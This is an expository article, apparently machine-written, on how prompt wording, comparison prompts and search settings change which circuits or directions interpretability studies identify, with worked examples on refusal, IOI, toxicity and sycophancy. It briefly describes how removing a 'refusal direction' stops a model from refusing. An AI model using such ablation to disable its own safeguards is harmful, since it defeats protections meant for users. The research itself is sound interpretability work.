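# How the wording of prompts affects where interpretability studies locate a behaviour in a language model

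## Localising a behaviour, and how prompts enter the result

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. One of its basic tasks is localisation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines this as identifying the model components responsible for particular functions. The result may be a few components that let a model finish a sentence with the right name, or a direction in its internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request.

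To get such a result, researchers run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and usually also on comparison prompts that do not. The result therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. If researchers reword the requests, translate them or choose other comparison prompts, the same method may single out different parts of the same network. Refusal is a good case for studying this because models decline requests for very different reasons and people can phrase the same request in many ways.

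### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities for the next token.

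The activations of any of these parts are the numbers it produces on a given prompt. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a sparse autoencoder and treat its features as components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set.

### Activation patching

The most direct way to localise a behaviour is to copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and watch the output. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. On the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris" and the researcher stores its activations. On the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", the model answers "Rome". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the first run. If the answer shifts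 towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every head or layer shows which ones shift the answer.

A common output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after the patch. The patch has restored 2 of the 8 points of difference between the runs, so the component's normalised score is 0.25.

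Researchers can also patch the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with small logic circuits. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, although A matters. If either one is enough, breaking A alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of the method for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after a restoring patch as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. In the first case, that interpretation would wrongly rule out A.

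The choice of comparison prompt affects which parts of a model a patching experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda keep the prompt "The Colosseum is in" fixed and patch in activations from other prompts. Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" show where the model stores the language of the prompt. Activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it handles the landmark and recalls the fact. A third pair, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", shows which parts determine the attribute the model retrieves. Patching does not reveal components that both prompts need equally, so swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will not reveal components that deal with political leaders in general.

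Even two standard ways of corrupting the same prompt can give different results. Earlier work on GPT-2 XL (2019) added random noise to the words naming the subject and found that factual recall was concentrated in early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was no longer salient when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text, though they call their evidence tentative.

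### Gradient estimates and circuits

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes too expensive in large models. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Let *a* be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch would make to it, and *M* the output measure. The true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

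The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the output at the starting point, and the estimate assumes that slope stays constant. If *M* were *a*², a patch from 1 to 3 would change the output by 8, but the estimate would be 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the largest part of the error comes from the curvature of the network downstream of the component. Across three model families, this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

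The same method works for edges, the connections between components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then prunes the least important ones. A later variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which handles curvature better.

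Pruning leaves a circuit, a small subgraph said to carry out the behaviour. Researchers usually check its faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Pruning turns each edge's graded score into a decision to keep or remove it. If the rule is to keep the 100 highest-scoring edges, a tiny change in score can replace the 100th edge with the 101st.

### Probes and directions

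Some methods compare activations across sets of prompts without swapping any activations. For example, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at a given point in the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

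A still simpler method subtracts one average from another. For layer *l* and token position *i*, the refusal direction is

$$r_{i,l} = \bar{x}_{i,l}^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{i,l}^{\,\text{harmless}},$$

where each term on the right is the mean activation over a set of prompts. Researchers then test the direction by adding it to the residual stream, which should make the model refuse harmless requests, or by removing it, which should stop refusals. With such tests *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made the case that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

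The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, wanted or not. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, computes the direction from 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, all under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that every unsafe prompt in AdvBench is phrased as an order. If the harmless set also contains questions, part of the difference in means may reflect grammar. A direction that does well in the intervention test probably captures more than grammar, but any grammatical difference is still part of the vector.

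### What the average is an average of

For a single pair of prompts, the importance of a component is the change in output when its activity is swapped. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, whose experiments show how unstable circuits can be, write the score of component *e* as

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

Here *x* is the eliciting prompt, *x′* the comparison prompt, *M<sub>e</sub>(x)* the activation of *e* on *x*, and *Y* the output measure. (Many patching studies run the swap in reverse, restoring clean activity.) For example, *x* could be a request for a fraudulent email, *x′* a request for an innocent email, and *Y* the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". If *Y* is 5 on the fraudulent request and falls to 3 when one head's activation is replaced with its activation on the innocent request, the head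 scores −2, which means it was pushing the model towards refusal.

Nobody wants a claim about one pair, so researchers average:

$$\mu_e(D) = \text{the mean of } S(e, x, x') \text{ over pairs drawn from } D, \qquad \hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i).$$

The first quantity is the target, and the second is the value computed from *n* pairs. The distribution *D* is part of the target's definition. Suppose that the head scores −2 on average when the request is an order and 0 when it is a question. A prompt set made only of orders gives −2, an even mixture gives −1, and a set of questions gives 0. All three numbers are correct, each for a different distribution. The head's importance for refusal is therefore undefined until someone states which refusals and which comparisons are meant.

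When two localisations disagree, then, there are three possible sources.

The first is sampling, because scores vary from pair to pair and a finite set of pairs gives a noisy mean. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.35 for 32 pairs and below 0.1 for 450. Directions are also averages, so they carry the same kind of noise. The persona study used 450 prompts on each side, whereas *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32.

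The second source is estimation error, which arises when a study uses a gradient to approximate the real swap. Exact patching on the same pairs reveals this error. The error also depends on the prompts, because its leading term grows with the square of δ, the gap between the activations on the two prompts. A more distant comparison prompt can therefore make the estimate worse, which can look like a change of location.

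If the maps still differ after the researcher uses more data and exact patching, the difference is real, and a difference in mechanism becomes a serious possibility. The model may handle orders through one set of heads and questions through another. That conclusion requires a change in the eliciting prompt. If only the comparison prompt changes, the model's computation on *x* stays the same, and the new map shows a different aspect of it.

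### Elicitation choices

An elicitation choice is any decision about how to get a model to show a behaviour and how to measure it. The table illustrates the main choices with a single request.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Write an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password." | "Can you write an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password?" |
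| Language | The English order above | "Rédige un e-mail qui amène un collègue à révéler son mot de passe." |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | "You teach office staff to recognise fraud." |
| Template | The markers that a chat model expects around a user's turn | The bare text |
| Comparison prompt | "Write an email that reminds a colleague to change a password." | "Name three rivers in Spain." |
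| Token position | The last token of the request | The last token before the reply |
| Output measure | The logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure" | A judge's verdict on the full reply |

Several of these choices change how often models refuse. Xie and colleagues rewrote 440 unsafe orders in 20 ways and tested them on eight models. Phrasing the orders as questions lowered compliance by 1 to 13 percentage points in six models and raised it slightly in the other two. Translation had larger and less consistent effects. For example, Malayalam versions raised compliance by 38 points in Llama-3-8B but lowered it by 58 in Mistral-7B, which handles the language poorly. Leaving out the template markers raised compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama-2 and Gemma models but hardly affected Llama-3. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) shows that false refusals also vary with the social identity the prompt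 assigns to the model.

The refusal rate can change without a change in location, since the same heads may just have a weaker effect. A change in the rate still complicates the comparison, because a reworded set may contain many requests that the model now answers, and averaging over those mixes refusal with compliance. For one of their analyses, Joad and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only harmful prompts that the model refused and benign ones that it answered, though this made *D* narrower.

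The token position a researcher examines determines which stage of the computation they see. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computes a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, but the two produced opposite behaviour in a prompting task designed to tell them apart. A researcher who measured only refusal rates on harmless requests could have mistaken them for the same direction.

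The result also depends on how the output is scored. The persona study on false refusals counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with one of a list of phrases, which included "I cannot" but also "no,", which can open an ordinary answer. Xie and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and which they report in per cent. Keyword matching scored 37, and a small Mistral model that they had trained on human judgements scored 81. The prompt and the scoring method can also change together unintentionally. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores refusal by the typical first tokens of a refusal in each language, which is sensible but means that changing the prompt's language also changes the scoring.

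### What "refusal" covers

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories, grouped under things a model should not do and things it cannot do. Joad and colleagues use four groups: safety and content policy, limits of capability, underspecified requests, and over-refusal. Combining these schemes with the topics in SORRY-Bench gives the following types.

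- Harm: the request would help someone break the law, injure people or expose private data, as the password email would.
- Politics and other topics that a developer may prefer to avoid, such as campaign material or legal advice.
- A rule in the system prompt, for instance when a shop's assistant may discuss only orders and deliveries.
- Lack of knowledge, because the event happened after the training data ends or because nobody knows the answer.
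- Lack of ability: the model cannot produce video, or the user asks how its lunch tasted.
- An unclear or incomplete request, such as "fix the error in my program" with no program attached.
- No valid ground at all, when the model takes a harmless request for a harmful one. This is over-refusal, or false refusal.

The types overlap. A text-only model asked for a graphic violent picture has two grounds for declining, so von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories. The ground a reply states is another variable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to harmful requests by whether the model gives no reason, says it is unable to comply, cites its rules or calls the request wrong. Most of their 16 models mainly called the request wrong. They judged compliance by whether the reply provides the requested content, since models sometimes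 announce a refusal and then provide it anyway.

The word "refusal" covers all of these cases, but studies define it differently. Under the judge prompt in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a deflection is a refusal, and so is a clarifying question that comes without help. By that standard, "Which program do you mean?" is a refusal, although it is the best available answer to the incomplete request in the list. A direction computed from AdvBench prompts, by contrast, is based only on harmful requests, so calling it the refusal direction assumes that the other types of refusal share it.

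### Measuring overlap between two localisations

Researchers mostly compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges share 60, they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges in total, so the index is 60/140, or about 0.43. People who read this as a percentage of agreement will be too pessimistic, because each circuit shares 60 per cent of its edges with the other. A difference in size also lowers the index, so a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.5.

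Two random sets of 100 edges from a graph of 30,000 share a third of an edge on average, which gives an index of about 0.002. Exceeding that figure proves little, because some components matter for almost any text. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so circuits for two unrelated behaviours may well share edges there. A more informative comparison for 0.43 is the index that the same method gives for two random halves of a single prompt set, where wording and type of request stay the same.

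## Circuits recomputed on new samples, new wording and new comparison prompts

Researchers can test how much a circuit depends on its prompts by repeating the search with the same model and method, changing one thing about the prompts, and measuring how much the new circuit overlaps with the old one. They can draw a new sample of the same kind of prompt, change the wording or use new comparison prompts. Overlap shows only whether the search returns the same edges, not whether the old edges would still control the behaviour under the new wording.

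### New samples and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search under several kinds of change in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using three standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In Greater-Than, the prompt describes a period that began in a year such as 1732, and the model has to complete the final year so that it is later than the first. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose the singular or plural form of a verb.

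They began with exact patching on IOI and Greater-Than, which was practical only in GPT-2 small. They measured each edge's effect separately on every pair of prompts, and the standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean. When they used EAP to estimate the same effects from gradients, the estimates were generally smaller, and their standard deviation often exceeded their mean.

Averaging over 100 pairs would reduce these spreads to standard errors of about 5 and 10 per cent of the mean, which matter only for edges near the cut-off. The circuit's stability therefore depends on how many edges are near the cut-off, which researchers can find out by running the search again.

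Méloux and colleagues recomputed circuits with EAP-IG on three kinds of dataset. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each repeated some prompts and left out roughly a third. They also generated new datasets of the same kind, and they paraphrased the prompts. Across all models and tasks, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. They concluded that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts themselves.

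However, the three averages do not cover the same tasks, because the researchers considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. The table gives the five combinations that all three averages include.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
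| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap between the bootstrap and the paraphrases grows when the tasks are matched, so the missing task does not explain it. The figure for new datasets is odd. The bootstrap imitates fresh sampling, so two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, but the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets. Something other than which examples were sampled probably changed between the two experiments, perhaps the size or source of the data.

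The circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model, supports the same conclusion. For IOI in the two Llama models, it was 0.66 and 0.69 in the bootstrap experiment but between 0.15 and 0.22 in the other two experiments. A circuit that disagrees with the model on about two-thirds of prompts explains the behaviour poorly, so its instability is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

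New datasets are therefore a fairer comparison for the paraphrases, since the circuits in those two columns have similar errors. On IOI, the two columns differ by no more than 0.02 in any model. On Greater-Than, the paraphrased circuits overlap less than the new-dataset circuits in one Llama model and much more in the other. The evidence supports the claim that, on IOI, paraphrasing changes the circuit about as much as a new set of prompts does. This claim is narrower than the averages suggest, and it does not establish that wording matters less than sampling.

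Some of these circuits are also too small for the index to be informative. With the usual EAP-IG settings, the IOI circuit has seven edges in both Llama models. Replacing one of the seven lowers the index from 1 to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. In the base Llama model, the bootstrap index for IOI had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small has only one edge, so its score of 1.00 means only that the same edge ranked first every time. Without this circuit, the overall bootstrap average falls from 0.56 to 0.50. No other bootstrap figure reaches 0.8, which the authors tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

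### Rewording an instruction and renaming its labels

A second paraphrase test has better reference points and larger circuits. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade texts. They traced circuits with a version of EAP that also scores edges between different token positions, which a model needs to compare two sentences. They measured the output as the expected rating, which is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5 weighted by the model's probability for each. Each pair of prompts had one text that deserved a high rating and one that deserved a low rating.

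They repeated the search with paraphrased prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The milder paraphrase changed only the instruction. On the grammar task, for example, it replaced a question about how acceptable the sentence is with a command to rate it. The stronger paraphrase also renamed the labels in the prompt, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and "Premise:" to "Statement A:".

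The researchers also split the original data at random into two halves, traced a circuit on each half and measured the overlap between the two circuits. They repeated this ten times for each task. The table shows the percentage overlap between circuits of 100 edges.

| Model and task | Two halves, same wording | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76 | 68 | 50 |
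| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| Mean | 65 | 62 | 42 |

Random sets of edges overlapped by less than 7 per cent. Feldhus and colleagues illustrate their main result with larger circuits of 200 edges on the inference task in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit from reworded prompts overlapped with the original by 74.9 per cent, compared with a split-half ceiling of 65 to 70 per cent and a random baseline below 5 per cent.

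Two circuits traced with exactly the same wording, but on different halves of the examples, overlap by only 65 per cent on average (first column). The mean overlap between circuits for orders and questions is 62 per cent, and the choice of examples alone can produce a difference of this size. The 62 per cent figure therefore does not show that the model handles orders and questions through partly different circuits. Renaming the labels has a larger effect, lowering the mean overlap to 42 per cent, well below the split-half average.

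The split-half figure is a rough guide, and "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for it. A circuit traced on half the data is noisier than one traced on the whole set, which is probably why the reworded circuits exceed the ceiling in two rows. The split-half overlap can depend heavily on the amount of data. When Gemma-3-12B rated Yelp reviews, the overlap was 22 per cent with 145 pairs and 47 per cent with 500.

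Comparison with the ceiling may also understate the effect of paraphrasing, because the reworded prompts appear to contain the same sentences as the originals. If so, the two circuits don't differ through sampling, and a rewording with no effect should give an overlap close to 100 per cent. An overlap of 62 per cent then means that rewording the instruction changes the top edges about as much as replacing all the example sentences would. Feldhus and colleagues describe their result in much the same terms. By that standard, rewording still has a modest effect.

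The heads and MLPs in the circuits changed less than the edges between them. At 100 edges, the reworded circuits shared on average 69 per cent of their heads and MLPs with the original, and the circuits with renamed labels shared 58 per cent. This may be partly because some heads carry information from the content of a prompt to its instruction and labels, so new labels could alter the connections even where the same heads stay involved. Edge overlap was lower in smaller circuits. In the worst case, the similarity task in Qwen2.5-7B with renamed labels, it was 42 per cent at 200 edges and 18 per cent at 50.

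These circuits reproduce the behaviour. On all six combinations in the table, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the two prompts of a pair. The high error that makes some of the Llama results hard to interpret is not a problem here.

The effect of renaming labels looks larger when compared with the effect of changing the task. Feldhus and colleagues report that circuits for different grading tasks overlap by 24 to 49 per cent. The overlap for circuits with renamed labels is 32 to 50 per cent, almost entirely within that range. Edge overlap alone therefore hardly distinguishes renaming the fields of a grammar prompt from switching to judging sentence similarity.

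Changing the requested form of the answer also had a strong effect. On the grammar task, the researchers traced one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a yes-or-no verdict on the same sentences. Of the 17 attention heads analysed in Gemma-3-12B, 3 were in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the yes-or-no circuit. Some of the difference between the two circuits may come from the output measure, which has to change along with the instruction because a yes-or-no answer has no expected rating.

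### New comparison prompts

A paraphrase usually changes both prompts in a pair. Changing only the comparison prompt gives a cleaner test of how the choice of comparison prompt affects the result, because the model's activity on the eliciting prompt stays the same.

Méloux and colleagues made their comparison input by adding random noise to the input token embeddings of the eliciting prompt, instead of using a second prompt. They traced circuits in GPT-2 small at nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5. The identified edges changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. Perhaps noise of that strength wipes out the information in some components but leaves it intact in others. A circuit found at one noise strength may not hold for larger or smaller disturbances.

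Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, varied the comparison prompts in a more familiar way, by taking them from different collections of text. Their circuits consist of sparse-autoencoder features at several layers of Gemma-2-2B. They draw an edge between two features in neighbouring layers of this set if both are active on the same prompt and their directions in the residual stream are sufficiently similar. The score of an edge *e* is

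$$S(e) = P(e \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(e \mid \text{comparison prompts}),$$

where *P* is the share of prompts on which the edge is present. The method keeps up to 30 edges with the highest scores. It involves no patching, and the authors accept that an edge of this kind is only a candidate for a causal link. To test the circuit as a whole, they average the directions of its features at each layer and use the resulting vectors to steer the model away from the behaviour.

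They applied the test to writing toxic continuations of web text and to sycophancy, which here means the tendency to choose the survey answer that agrees with the opinion of the person asking. They kept the target prompts and replaced the comparison prompts with either a new sample from the same domain, Wikipedia articles, or general web pages from the OpenWebText collection. They also redrew both the target and comparison prompts at random, twice.

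| Behaviour | New prompts | Edge overlap (Jaccard) | Vector similarity (cosine) | Reduction in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | None (original circuit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | Comparison, same domain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Comparison, Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | Comparison, OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Toxicity | Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 |
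| Sycophancy | None (original circuit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | Comparison, same domain | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Comparison, Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | Comparison, OpenWebText | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | Both sets redrawn | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

The last column shows how much the average probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer fell. When general web text was used as the comparison for toxicity, the circuit kept almost none of its original edges. The steering vector still pointed in a broadly similar direction and kept about 70 per cent of its effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, since different sets of toxicity-related features can have nearly the same mean direction. Two studies could therefore publish toxicity circuits that share almost no edges and still steer the model in much the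 same way.

The cosine of 0.60 is less impressive than it looks, because about 0.35 is a better baseline than zero. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as this model's residual stream would have a cosine near zero, but the useless sycophancy vectors in the table have cosines of 0.33 and 0.35 with the useful one. Vectors from this method evidently have something in common regardless of the behaviour.

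Drawing a new random sample of prompts also substantially changes which edges are in the circuit. For toxicity, the Wikipedia comparison gave an overlap of 0.36, slightly below the 0.43 from redrawing both sets of prompts at random. In a separate stability test, however, circuits from two random draws had an overlap of 0.77. The Wikipedia result is ordinary sampling variation if judged against 0.43, but a real effect of the comparison text if judged against 0.77. The OpenWebText result is far below both figures.

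When Wikipedia or web text served as the comparison for sycophancy, the circuits shared no edges with the original and steering had no effect. The formula for *S* shows how this can happen. Suppose one edge responds to lettered answer options and appears on 90 per cent of the sycophancy prompts, while another is linked to agreeing with the user and appears on 60 per cent. If the comparison prompts are also survey questions, the first edge might appear on 90 per cent of them and the second on 20 per cent. The scores are then 0 and 0.4, and the search picks the agreement edge. Neither edge appears on Wikipedia text, so the scores there are 0.9 and 0.6, and the answer-option edge ranks first. The circuit has only 30 edges, so enough edges like the first would leave no room for those linked to agreement.

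The authors attribute the failure to the missing multiple-choice format. This seems right for Wikipedia and OpenWebText, but it cannot explain the result in the same-domain row. There the comparison prompts were presumably survey questions of the original kind, yet the reduction in sycophancy still fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Redrawing both sets left the reduction nearly unchanged at 0.073. This may be chance, since the experiment covers one small model and the same-domain row appears to rest on a single draw, but it suggests that matching the format of the comparison prompts may not be enough.

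Refusal studies run the same risk when their harmful and harmless prompts differ in form as well as in content.

### Changing the search while the prompts stay fixed

The effect of new prompts is easier to judge when compared with the effect of a new search method. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the search on the same data. The configurations differed in how they estimated gradients, whether they combined scores across prompts by sum or median, and whether they replaced an activation with its value on the corrupted prompt or with an average. For each task, the researchers compared the seven circuits with the most central one, which they call the median circuit.

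In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the Greater-Than circuits had 10 edges and shared three of them with the 28-edge median circuit, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Because the circuits differ in size, the index would have been only about 0.36 even if all 10 edges had been shared, but three out of 10 is still a small overlap. On IOI, a nine-edge circuit shared one edge with the six-edge median circuit.

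The Greater-Than circuits nevertheless performed almost equally well. Six of the seven had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. The model may contain several routes to the answer, each good enough by itself, and different settings may find different ones. The error measure may also be too coarse to separate a good circuit from a mediocre one. In either case, low overlap between two circuits does not show that one is wrong.

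In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed but drew on a small pool of edges. The researchers varied the sampling and all the search settings at once and collected 330 Greater-Than circuits. Together, these circuits used 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges, or 1.4 per cent. The most frequent edge was in 92 per cent of the circuits and the fiftieth most frequent was in 49 per cent.

Feldhus and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in larger models. They traced their grading circuits again, computing the gradients a different way. At 200 edges, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 42 per cent of their edges on average, against a random baseline below 6 per cent. Changing the method changed the circuit about as much as renaming the labels in the prompt did. If two groups use different methods and publish different circuits for the same behaviour, the disagreement is therefore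 no evidence that their prompts mattered.

### Parts that belong to every circuit

High overlap after a change of wording is also ambiguous, because the shared components may carry out the behaviour under both wordings or may matter for almost any prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures both the consistency and the specificity of circuits. It defines a circuit as consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt within a task, and as specific if removing it damages its own task more than it damages others.

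The researchers studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single neurons.

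With EAP-IG, a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the units selected on a single prompt. For neuron circuits, the median was 3.9 per cent. To measure specificity, the researchers removed circuits by setting their activations to zero and tested the model's accuracy. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits are stable but hardly specific to a task. The difference was 29.4 points for neuron circuits, which are specific but barely recur. Relevance patching, a different attribution method, gave the same contrast, although its circuits of heads and blocks were slightly more specific, with a difference of 5.4 points.

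The lack of specificity comes from overlap between the circuits of different tasks. Under EAP-IG, the coarse circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Seven of the ten most frequent edges in the GPT-2 experiment also start from an MLP. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work that every task depends on, such as converting tokens into a usable form.

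Removing only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's made little difference to how specific the damage was to that task. For most tasks, it harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where it eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on that task and 25 per cent of the accuracy on the others.

An overlap figure therefore needs a lower reference point as well as an upper one. Suppose a refusal circuit made of heads and MLP blocks has an index of 0.6 with the circuit for reworded requests. If two halves of the original data give 0.65, the two circuits look almost the same. But if the circuit for an unrelated task, such as addition, also gives 0.55, most of the agreement may come from parts that are not specific to refusal. Méloux and colleagues report no cross-task figure, so some of their 0.80 for paraphrases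 may come from parts that unrelated tasks also use.

Neurons have the opposite problem. If only 3.9 per cent of the neurons selected on one prompt belong to the task's circuit, we would expect little overlap between two phrasings even if wording had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found sparse-autoencoder features about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, which fits the low edge overlaps in the CircuitSteer experiment. Most studies average the scores over all prompts before selecting units, which may give more stable sets than selecting on each prompt and taking a majority.

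The two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, again disagreed considerably. Given the same task and prompts, they produced coarse circuits with an index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

Li and Subramani's tasks have short answers, and none involves refusing a request, so the exact figures may not apply to refusals or longer answers. Their method is still useful because they selected components on each prompt before pooling the results. Most other circuits in these experiments come from scores averaged over a whole prompt set, which can hide a circuit that is used for only one template.

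## Circuits traced one prompt at a time

Researchers can test whether a model handles differently worded prompts in different ways by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt and checking whether prompts with similar wording have similar circuits.

### The indirect-object task and its variants

Much of this work uses indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". Anna is the indirect object, and Tom, who appears twice, is the subject. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and described it as a three-step algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appear more than once, and outputs the one left. Duplicate-token heads detect that Tom has appeared before, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer attention away from him, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the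 output.

This algorithm uses the names in a prompt and ignores the rest of the wording. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on two prompt variants that the algorithm should not be able to solve. DoubleIO adds a short sentence such as "Anna was happy" before Tom gives the book, so both names appear twice and discarding duplicates leaves no name. TripleIO mentions Anna a third time, so a circuit that suppresses the most frequent name should give the wrong answer, Tom.

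They ran the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

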